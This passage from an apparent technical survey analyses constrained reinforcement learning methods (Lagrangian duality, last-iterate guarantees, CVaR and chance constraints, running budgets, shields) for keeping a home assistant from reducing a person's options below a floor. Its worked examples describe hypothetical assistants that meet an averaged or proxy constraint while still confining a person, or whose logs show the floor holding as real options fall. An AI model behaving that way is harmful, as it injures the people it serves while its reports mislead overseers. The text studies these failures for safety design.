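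Let $P^\star$ be the highest reward of any policy that keeps the floor. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian, $d(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$, is an upper bound on $P^\star$, because the added term is never negative for a policy that keeps the floor. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this bound. If the lowest bound $D^\star$ is above $P^\star$, the difference is called the duality gap, and no multiplier makes maximizing the Lagrangian equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

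*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if the rewards and constraint quantities are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy.

The proof uses the curve of the best achievable reward at each floor the designer could set. If we mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different floors, some policy has exactly that mixture as its occupancy measure, and its reward and average options are the same mix of the originals. The best reward for an intermediate floor is therefore at least as high as the straight line between the two points, so the curve is concave. This means a straight line can touch the curve from above at the chosen floor, and the steepness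 of that line is the multiplier.

In the three-plan house, mixing Open and Blocked gives the best reward for an average floor of $f$ bits, which is $12-4f$. Each extra bit lowers the reward by 4, so the best multiplier is 4. With that multiplier, Open, Blocked and their two-to-one mix from the previous section all score 4, while Partial scores 3. Whenever the best multiplier is positive, the optimal policy's average empowerment equals the floor.

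The condition about room to spare holds here because Open is 1 bit above the floor. It fails when the shortfall limit is zero, because no policy can have a negative shortfall. In that case, with finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality still makes the duality gap zero, but there is no longer a general bound on how large the multiplier has to be. If no policy can keep the floor, the multiplier grows without limit.

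A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of $P^\star$ by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\epsilon B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the task reward and the constrained quantity, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter floor. In the house, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $(12+4\times 3)\times 1=24$, out of a total discounted reward of 400.

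That 6% loss is tolerable, but it rests on an assumption that may not hold. Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and perhaps its variance. If the three plans were positions on a dial, with Partial in the middle, the best policy would favor both ends over the middle, and a bell-shaped distribution cannot do that.

They also tested the theory in a grid world where an agent could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the policy step exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly, toward a small range around zero. Coarser policies left larger gaps, and with the coarsest policy, the agent never learned the task.

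### Why a policy-dependent measure breaks the theorem

The proof requires each constrained quantity to be a fixed function of state and action, but empowerment also depends on the assistant's current policy. Mixing two occupancy measures therefore does not necessarily mix the person's options in the same proportion, as the two-button example showed.

The house can have a real gap for this reason. Suppose again that the person must choose a destination before the assistant draws the day's plan. If the assistant draws Open with probability $p$ and Blocked otherwise, then for $p$ around 0.7 the person has $p\log_2 7$ bits. Keeping 2 bits requires $p\ge 0.71$, so an assistant that draws afresh each morning can earn at most about 3.45 per day.

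The dual value is still 4. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the assistant's score is now a convex function of the mix, so a pure plan maximizes it. The best score is therefore still the largest of $\lambda$, 3 and $12-2\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=4$. The duality gap is about 0.55, and no multiplier makes the 71% mix the best response. The two-to-one mix that training produces on average would leave the person below the floor.

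This calculation only shows that the theorem can fail for such measures. We don't know how large the gap would be for a realistic assistant. The frozen measures and goal minimums from the previous section avoid the problem because their constraints are linear, though for goal minimums they are linear over histories.

### Why the last policy can break the floor

Even with fixed measurements, a zero duality gap guarantees that the right multiplier exists but does not determine which policy training will return. The assistant in the house always chooses Blocked when the multiplier is just below 4 and always chooses Open when it is just above 4. With a step size of 1, a starting multiplier of 0 and ties going to Blocked, training runs as follows.

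| Round | Price | Best plan | Options (bits) | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Blocked | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Blocked | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Blocked (tie) | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Open | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | Open | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Blocked (tie) | 0 | 6 |

From round 3 on, the rounds repeat in groups of three, one Blocked and two Open, and each group averages exactly 2 bits. But if training stops after a Blocked round, the designer deploys an assistant that confines the person to one room every day.

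Smaller steps don't fix this. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier eventually varies only between 4.0 and 4.2 and the dual value is close to its optimum, but the policy still jumps between Blocked and Open. Convergence of the multiplier or the dual value is therefore poor evidence that the final policy is good. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, when several policies are optimal at the best multiplier, the solution may have to be a mixture of them.

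The running average behaves better for a simple reason. Each round changes the price by $\eta$ times the amount by which options missed the floor. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f-\bar b_k)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

In the table, the Lagrange multiplier never exceeds 6, so the accumulated deficit never exceeds 6 bits. After 600 rounds, average empowerment is therefore at most 0.01 bits below the floor.

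Training also settles on a different policy if the designer limits shortfall instead of averaging options, because Open then earns no credit for its extra bit. Partial now beats Open at every value of the Lagrange multiplier, and it beats Blocked once the multiplier exceeds 4.5. With a shortfall limit of zero and a step size of 1, the multiplier goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, then stops changing because the assistant chooses Partial every day. No weight on a plain bonus could produce this. With a limit of 0.2 bits, training cycles through nine Partial rounds and one Blocked round, so the last policy is usually Partial, which meets the floor.

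A shortfall limit of zero seems better in this house, but it is fragile in larger problems because the Lagrange multiplier can then never fall. A learned policy that still picks Blocked occasionally, because it explores or because its network is imperfect, will keep raising the multiplier for as long as training continues.

### Getting one policy that keeps the floor

The oldest guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, where the designer saves every policy from training and picks one at random to run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only in expectation over the random pick. In the house example, if the designer picked one saved policy for each household, about one household in three would be permanently blocked.

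#### Smoothing the response

Last-iterate methods aim for a guarantee on the final policy itself. They usually add a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature $\tau$, so that the policy changes gradually as the multiplier changes. In a one-step problem like the house example, the best policy then picks each plan with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.5$, the multiplier that meets the floor is about 4.12, and the assistant uses Open on 62% of days, Partial on 7% and Blocked on 31%. Empowerment averages 2 bits, and the reward is 3.93, slightly below the exact solution's 4. The multiplier settles at this value with a step size of 0.25 but still oscillates with a step size of 1.

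Lu and colleagues also shrink the multiplier $\lambda$ slightly at each update. This shrinkage, whose strength they call $\mu$, further damps the multiplier's movement, but it leaves empowerment $\mu\lambda$ bits below the floor once the multiplier settles. In the house, the shortfall is about 0.04 bits if $\mu=0.01$. A designer could compensate by training with a slightly higher floor.

They prove that the final policy comes within a constant multiple of a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of every constraint. The number of policy-gradient evaluations depends on how thoroughly the algorithm optimizes the policy between price changes:

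| Policy updates per price change | Evaluations, up to logarithms | Cost of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly solve the policy problem each time | $1/\epsilon^{2}$ | 4 times |
| One update, ordinary start | $1/\epsilon^{5}$ | 32 times |
| One update, after a good initial policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | about 11 times |

Unlike most earlier proofs, this one doesn't require every state to have a nonzero chance of being the starting state in training. It still assumes Slater's condition and fixed constraint rewards. In a small test with two actions, an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the paper's method reached zero error in both reward and constraint.

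The main versions of these theorems also assume exact values for each policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) treats the harder case where the algorithm has to explore an unknown environment. For problems small enough to list all the states, it reduces the number of training episodes needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ from the order of $\epsilon^{-14}$ to $\epsilon^{-6}$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many. The paper also extends the guarantee to some problems with too many states to list. In a synthetic example, the regularized method was stable and the unregularized one oscillated more.

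These results are useful because they make an averaged floor reliable, but they don't make it stronger. The smoothed assistant still confines the person to one room on 31% of days. Because the randomness bonus gives every plan some probability, this kind of method can't return an assistant that never chooses Blocked.

#### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian changes the shape of the penalty instead. It adds a term proportional to the square of the violation, so a large violation is penalized more per bit than a small one. In the house, with a starting multiplier of 0 and a penalty factor $\rho=4$, the best mix of Open and Blocked averages 1 bit, which is 1 bit below the floor. The update raises the multiplier by $\rho$ times this shortfall, to 4, and the best response is then exactly the two-to-one mix. Training reaches the constrained optimum after one multiplier update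 and stays there.

This works because the squared penalty applies to the average across days. If the designer squared each day's violation separately, the assistant would again compare three fixed scores and choose a single plan, unless the top scores tied.

#### Controlling the price better

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats updating the multiplier $\lambda$ as a control problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late, so the multiplier keeps rising until the policy is back above the floor, and by then it is too high. The PID method adds a proportional term that responds to the current violation and a derivative term that responds when the violation is growing. In the version *CSPO* describes, the algorithm also divides the policy objective by $1+\lambda$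 so that a large multiplier doesn't cause very large policy updates.

PID control can reduce oscillation caused by delay, but it can't make the assistant in the house settle on the optimal mix of plans, because at every value of the Lagrange multiplier either one pure plan is best or plans tie. It also lacks the convergence guarantees of the last-iterate methods.

In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) start from a related problem with the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so the exact best multiplier jumps between zero and its maximum. They replace this jump with a smoother response, and their method met its average cost budget in all six settings they tested.

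#### Keeping the price after training

Another approach makes use of the cycling. The designer gives the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. In the house example, the assistant would choose Blocked when the multiplier is low and Open when it is high, so each household would get the cycle in the table. The inequality for the accumulated deficit then applies to each household's actual days, which is a stronger guarantee than one about the average over households.

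The bound depends on the step size and the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the assistant would choose Blocked at least 20 days in a row before the multiplier reached 4. Starting the multiplier near the value found in training avoids this long run. The assistant also has to keep measuring the person's options correctly while it works. Even then, the person is confined on one day in three.

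#### One price for each state

A single multiplier can't enforce a floor in every state. A multiplier high enough for a narrow hallway, where the robot can easily trap someone, may make the robot needlessly cautious in a garden. State-wise methods therefore train a second neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a multiplier for that state, $\lambda(s)$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Raising the multiplier for one state also raises it for similar states, including safe ones. When the policy starts avoiding a dangerous state, the network gets fewer training examples of it and can stop assigning it a high multiplier.

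Their method, ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty and changes how the multiplier network learns. For each sampled state $s$, the algorithm computes a target $\max(0,\lambda(s)+\rho F(s))$, where $F(s)$ measures future violations from $s$ and is zero when there are none. It then trains the network to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning, because direct gradient steps on its weights would not change the multipliers by the intended amounts.

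Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any policy the training sequence converges to, in a suitably weak sense, is optimal and satisfies the constraint from every starting state. The proof relies on strong assumptions. The networks must fit their targets exactly, the reward must be concave in the policy and the violations convex, and the available actions must form a convex set. The theorem doesn't cover even the three-plan house, because the assistant there picks from a list of separate plans. With a single constraint, an occupancy-measure argument removes the need for convexity, but that argument does not carry over easily to infinitely many constraints. In the paper's experiments, ALaM had better safety and reward than the comparison methods, but this is not evidence that the theorem's conditions held.

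### How well does it work in practice?

The tests below use simulated robots that must limit collisions, speed or falls. None of the tests measures a person's options, but they do show whether the algorithms meet the limits they are given.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did 2,480 training runs on eight standard tasks, four about navigation and four about speed. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value chosen from the map, the ordinary update, and PID control. They tested each at two cost limits per task, with ten random seeds per limit.

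| Multiplier | Settings where average cost exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the map | 7 of 16 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 |
| PID control | 7 of 16 |

The ordinary update was best at keeping cost within the limit, and it never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. At its worst, PID control averaged a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. No method was consistently best on cost and reward together, and the ranking changed with the limit even within one task. The comparison is not quite fair to PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, with the derivative term switched off.

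Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. On one navigation task, PID control had an average cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 8.4 across seeds, so roughly half of the runs presumably broke the limit. A designer deploys only one of the runs, and the average over seeds doesn't show whether that run stays within the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one the policy has to meet, which seems sensible for a floor on options too.

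Other studies that tuned PID control more carefully give mixed results. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning, and neither converged on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), PID control's violation rate on a task where a simulated car pushes an object was 51% with a derivative gain of 1 and 99.8% with a gain of 0.001. On a second task, it was above 99% at every gain tried. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits, which would matter for an assistant with a separate floor for each person in a household. All three papers propose competing methods, so there was some incentive to find weaknesses in PID control, but Spoor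 and colleagues, who had no rival algorithm to promote, also found no clear advantage for it.

The largest failures appear in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), an audit that gave two constrained solvers a budget of 0.05 falls per episode on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian uses the Lagrange multiplier updates described above. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead makes small policy updates and tries to satisfy an approximation of the constraint at each one. The table gives average falls per episode over the last 5% of training.

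| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Ant | 0.103 | 0.326 | 0.05 |
| Go1 (a four-legged robot) | 0.956 | 0.377 | 0.05 |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both met the budget on Half-Cheetah, where avoiding falls is easy, and both missed it on Ant and Go1. PPO-Lagrangian missed by factors of about 6.5 on Ant and 7.5 on Go1. The worst miss was CPO's on Go1, by a factor of 19.

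Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that poor tuning does not explain the failures. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since they used one implementation and a fixed amount of training. It is also unclear whether the budget was achievable. Their own method trains a policy alongside a separate recovery controller that takes over when the robot is about to lose its balance. With that controller switched off, their policy fell 0.12 times per episode on Ant and 0.39 times on Go1, which is also over the budget. The solver may therefore have missed a policy that met the budget, or there may have been no such policy within reach. A designer whose trained policy misses the floor will often face the same ambiguity.

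A second version of the audit limited steps outside a safe region around the robot's upright pose, rather than falls, and allowed 5 such steps per episode. On Ant, both solvers now met their limit, yet the robot fell more often over the whole of training than when falls were limited directly: at least 11,000 times with CPO, up from about 840, and at least 8,300 times with PPO-Lagrangian, up from about 3,600. Similarly, if a designer constrained an easily measured substitute for a person's options, such as a count of unlocked doors, the training log could show the floor holding while the person's actual options fell below it.

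## How can rare and severe losses of options be limited?

A designer can use a chance constraint to limit how often a person's options fall below the floor, or cap conditional value at risk to limit the average size of the worst losses. Either rule still lets someone lose all their options if it happens rarely enough. To cap what any one person can lose, the assistant has to keep a running total of the shortfall it has caused.

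### Frequency and depth

Let $L$ be the shortfall on a given day, in bits. A chance constraint requires

$$\Pr(L>d)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the shortfall the designer will tolerate and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With $d=0$, every drop below the floor counts. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the shortfall exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average shortfall over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases:

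$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min\{z:\Pr(L>z)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

The chance constraint is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le d$. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses this form of CVaR because the best $\nu$ is the value at risk, so an algorithm can search for $\nu$ while improving the policy.

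In the three-plan house, with $\varepsilon=10\%$, the possible requirements give the following results.

| Requirement | Best mix of plans | Blocked days per year | Task reward per day | VaR (bits) | CVaR (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options average at least 2 bits | Open 2/3, Blocked 1/3 | about 122 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| At most a 10% chance of breaking the floor | Partial 90%, Blocked 10% | about 37 | 3.9 | 0 | 2 |
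| CVaR of at most 0.5 bits | Partial 97.5%, Blocked 2.5% | about 9 | 3.225 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never below the floor | Partial always | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the weakness of a chance constraint. The value at risk in that row is 0 even though the worst tenth of days are all total losses. If the assistant used Blocked on 11% of days instead of 10%, the value at risk would rise from 0 to 2 bits.

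CVaR accounts for how severe losses are, but a CVaR limit can still permit rare, severe losses and constant small ones. The person in the third row still spends about nine days a year confined to one room. The plan that leaves three rooms open has a shortfall of about 0.42 bits, so an assistant could use it every day and stay under the 0.5-bit limit, even though the person would never have the four rooms the floor requires.

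For daily shortfalls, limiting the average may be better. If the assistant breaks the floor on no more than 10% of days, the CVaR is the average shortfall divided by 0.1, so the table's 0.5-bit CVaR limit is equivalent to limiting the average to 0.05 bits. Applying that limit to the average directly would allow the same nine Blocked days and would limit the three-room plan to about 12% of days.

These figures all assume that the person learns the day's plan before deciding where to go. If they have to choose first, the mix in the second row gives them about 1.63 bits of empowerment every day. Their empowerment is then below the floor every day instead of on one day in ten, yet the CVaR drops from 2 bits to 0.37, which would meet the 0.5-bit limit.

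### A daily limit and a yearly limit

A small daily risk can add up over a year. If the assistant has a 1% chance of breaching the floor each day, independently of other days, the chance of at least one breach in a year is $1-0.99^{365}$, or about 97%. The yearly chance can be much lower if breaches cluster. For example, if an assistant confines the same 1% of households every day and no others, the daily rate is still 1%, but only 1% of households experience a breach that year.

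A limit on the chance of any breach during the whole period is a joint chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe it as quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation replaces the joint constraint with a stricter condition, using the fact that the probability of at least one breach cannot exceed the expected number of breaches:

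$$\Pr(\text{any breach in } T \text{ days})\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{breach on day } t).$$

The right-hand side is an undiscounted total cost, which the methods of the previous sections can handle. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, it is enough to limit each household's expected number of breach days to 0.01 per year, or one day in 36,500. This limit is nearly exact when breaches are independent and rare, but needlessly strict when they cluster.

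CVaR is more useful when $L$ is the total over a longer period, because it can show whether a few households bear most of the loss. Suppose the assistant uses Blocked on 10% of days overall, so that the average monthly shortfall is 6 bits per household. If it chooses each household's Blocked days at random, the worst-off tenth of households have about 6 such days a month, a shortfall of 12 bits. If it blocks the same tenth of households every day, their shortfall is 60 bits. A limit of 15 bits on the CVaR of the monthly total permits the random choice but rules out blocking the same households every day. A chance constraint that lets 10% of households exceed 15 bits permits both.

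### Training on the worst episodes

The algorithm of Chow and colleagues extends Lagrangian training to CVaR. Applied to a floor on options, each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for many episodes, and record the reward and the total shortfall of each.
2. Raise $\nu$ if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes had a shortfall above it, and lower it if fewer did.
3. Change the policy so that high-reward episodes become more likely and episodes with a shortfall above $\nu$ become less likely, in proportion to the excess.
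4. Update the Lagrange multiplier as in ordinary Lagrangian training, using the estimated CVaR in place of the average.

The step sizes make $\nu$ adjust fastest and the multiplier slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if some policy stays strictly within the limit. For a chance constraint, the algorithm drops $\nu$ and counts the episodes that exceed the limit, so a slight excess affects the policy as much as a total loss of options.

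They tested the methods on a purchasing problem in which a buyer decides when to accept a randomly moving price. The constraint set a limit of 3 on the cost at the 95% confidence level. These are the results for the versions that learn a value function alongside the policy:

| Constraint | Average cost | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
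| CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

The chance-constrained buyer met its limit, with a value at risk of 2.30. But its worst 5% of purchases cost more on average than the unconstrained buyer's worst 5%. As in the house example, the constraint on this trained policy ignored how far losses exceeded the limit.

The simpler versions, which learn only from whole episodes, were more cautious than the limit required. Adding the CVaR limit raised the average cost from 1.18 to 2.00, and the CVaR ended at 2.00, although the limit allowed 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this excess caution to local optima.

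Their other test is closer to enforcing a minimum. In a simulator built from a large company's web traffic, an advertising system had to keep the average return from its worst 5% of customers at or above 0.12 clicks. On this measure, the two algorithms scored 0.037 and 0 without the constraint and 0.126 and 0.137 with it, so both met the target. The average over all customers fell from 0.40 to 0.29 clicks with one algorithm and from 0.58 to 0.25 with the other.

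### How many episodes does a tail estimate need?

Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes for the purchasing problem and 1,000,000 for the advertising problem. Running that many episodes is practical in a fast simulator, but not in people's homes.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain why tail estimates need so much data. If a policy breaks the limit with probability $p$, only about $pN$ of $N$ episodes are informative when counting violations. Estimating CVaR over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes uses about $\varepsilon N$. With 1,000 episodes, a breach probability of 1% and a CVaR over the worst 2%, that is 10 useful episodes for counting violations and 20 for CVaR. Estimating a 1% breach probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 episodes. Checking a finished policy takes fewer episodes.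 If 299 independent episodes contain no breach, we can be 95% confident that the breach probability is below 1%.

### Replacing the tail with a mean and a spread

Tangri and Calliess get around the shortage of tail data by using all the episodes to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount:

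$$\Pr(L\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\varepsilon$ gives $k=\sqrt{1/\varepsilon-1}$. The chance constraint therefore holds whenever

$$\mu+\sqrt{\tfrac1\varepsilon-1}\;\sigma\ \le\ d.$$

The multiplier is 3 for a 10% limit and 7 for a 2% limit. No bound can be tighter if it uses only the mean and standard deviation and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

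The Cantelli condition is stricter than a CVaR limit at the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the chance constraint. In the house example, with a tolerated shortfall of 1 bit and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the chance constraint allows Blocked on 10% of days, the CVaR limit on 5%, and the Cantelli condition on about 2.6%. The rewards are 3.9, 3.45 and 3.23, respectively.

The training algorithm, called Canary in the September 2026 version of the paper, builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO). Algorithms of this kind require constraints on sums of per-step costs, but the variance of a total is not such a sum. Canary therefore adds the cost accumulated so far, $y_t$, to the state. Without discounting, the squared total is then the sum of $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$ over the steps, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. At each update, Canary searches for the best small policy change that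 satisfies the Cantelli condition, and it takes a recovery step if there is none.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with three other constrained methods on simulated tasks, with a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding a cost budget. In EcoAnt, a robot walks on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must avoid hazardous areas. IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives the average violation probability over the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of 30 training runs that stayed within 2%.

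| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit | 4.8% (3%) | 4.5% (47%) | 35.4% (0%) |
| CPO with a violation count | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, though on PointGoal it tied with the CVaR version of CPO. It also gave up a lot of reward. On IcyLake it earned 0.67, while the other constrained methods earned between 0.93 and 1.0. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO with a violation count and 1,321 for an unconstrained algorithm.

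This reliability is a little worrying because it depended on the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run of Canary ended up violating the Cantelli condition, but most runs still met the 2% limit because the condition is so much stricter than the limit. A task whose costs came close to Cantelli's worst case would not have that safety margin.

Canary may also work less well for a floor on options than for a battery. Its statistical advantage depends on most episodes having some cost, because only those help to estimate the mean and spread. A walking robot always uses energy, but the shortfall is zero whenever the floor holds. If an assistant keeps the floor in 98% of episodes, only 2% are useful for the estimate, and the advantage over CVaR disappears. If the tolerated shortfall is zero, the condition also requires the mean and spread to be zero, so it rules out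 Blocked entirely.

A designer could get a denser signal by applying the inequality to the options themselves, requiring their mean minus three standard deviations to be at least 2 bits. But this penalizes variation even when it comes from good days. An assistant that used Open on half the days and Partial on the other half would never go below the floor. Its options would average 2.5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would score only 1 bit and fail the rule.

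Assuming a Gaussian distribution would make the condition much less strict. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this assumption for robots in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a distribution over all future constraint violations from each state and limits the CVaR of that distribution. For a Gaussian, the CVaR over the worst 10% is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The method can't use a limit of zero because the network's estimate of future violations is never exactly zero. Instead, it adjusts the limit during training, tightening it when an episode's actual cost exceeds the budget.

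Assuming a Gaussian can greatly underestimate how often constraints are violated. Given the means and spreads in Tangri and Calliess's experiments, a Gaussian would have predicted violation rates 2 million times too low on EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low on PointGoal. Günster and colleagues also tried a network that does not assume a Gaussian, which seems safer for losses that are usually zero and occasionally total.

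### Keeping a running budget

The methods so far constrain a distribution, so some unlucky household can always be in its tail. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, limit the total in every single run. They give the policy an extra input, the remaining budget $z$, which starts at the total shortfall the designer allows and shrinks as the assistant uses it:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-\ell(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

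Once $z$ falls below zero, the assistant receives an infinite penalty instead of its task reward. With the monthly budget of 4 bits described earlier, a third Blocked day would trigger the penalty. Because a shortfall is never negative, an overspent budget can't recover, so checking $z$ at every step is enough. This leaves an ordinary decision problem without constraints, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle.

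Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice they have to use a large finite penalty, so enough reward can again outweigh a risk to options. If the penalty for overspending is 1,000 and a risky action gains 9, the assistant will take the risk whenever the chance of overspending is below about 0.9%. A very large penalty causes numerical problems. On a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again.

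Each method was trained with five random seeds, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. On a pendulum task, no run with a tracked budget exceeded it, while Lagrangian methods and CPO both had runs that did. However, 500 runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. In more complex navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget even with tracking. Lagrangian training and CPO regularly exceeded the limit in these tasks, and a CVaR limit over the worst 1% also left a significant number of violations.

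A policy can also satisfy an average constraint while treating cases unequally. In the double-pendulum task, the methods with an average constraint learned to be safe from some starting positions and to pursue the task from others. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the policy's inputs but kept the penalty, the policy became overcautious and left much of the budget unused. An assistant that can't see how much shortfall it has already caused would probably do the same.

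The budget can change after training. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 worked across that range, so a household could presumably choose its own budget. However, each additional constraint adds another input, and Sootla and colleagues did not test more than one constraint. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes changing the starting budget over the course of training to reduce these violations.

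*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the text a language model writes. Each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a separate model assigns a safety cost to the partial answer. A small network takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input and guides a search over possible continuations, without retraining the language model.

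Their theorem again guarantees safety with probability 1, but the measured safety rates were 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3. The theorem describes an optimal policy, whereas the actual system uses a learned guide to search a limited number of continuations. If the underlying model rarely produces a safe continuation, the search may not find one. A home assistant with a budget for lost options would have the same problem whenever every plan it considered exceeded that budget.

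## Can a shield keep the floor at every step?

A shield can keep a person's empowerment at or above the floor at every step if the assistant starts from a state where that is possible and the shield's model covers everything that happens afterwards. Unlike the methods in the previous sections, which change what the assistant learns, a shield checks each action before the assistant takes it, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went.

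A shield has four parts: a model of how actions change the state, a set of states to avoid (here, those where the person's options are below the floor), a calculation of which actions keep the floor attainable, and a filter that blocks all other actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the filter. It can go before the policy and provide a list of permitted actions, or go after the policy and replace any action that isn't permitted. A filter placed after the policy also works on an assistant that has already been trained.

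### Why checking only the next state fails

The simplest filter checks whether an action would immediately take the person below the floor. This check can fail, as we can see by adding a fourth plan, Stack, to the house example. Under Stack, the assistant piles furniture in the hallway. Four rooms stay open that day, so the person has 2 bits, and the assistant earns 5. But the next day, Blocked is the only plan available. The day after that, the hallway is clear and all four plans are available again.

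A filter that checks only today's options rejects Blocked and permits Stack, but the next morning no option passes. An assistant behind this filter would alternate between Stack and Blocked, earn 8.5 a day on average, and confine the person to one room every second day.

The same thing happens in control engineering. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated emergency braking task in which the vehicle plans only five steps ahead. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can, but it can no longer avoid breaking the constraint. The paper calls a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the designer's constraint now, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will always exist. A normal morning in the house is both initially and endlessly feasible, but Stack leads to a morning that is neither.

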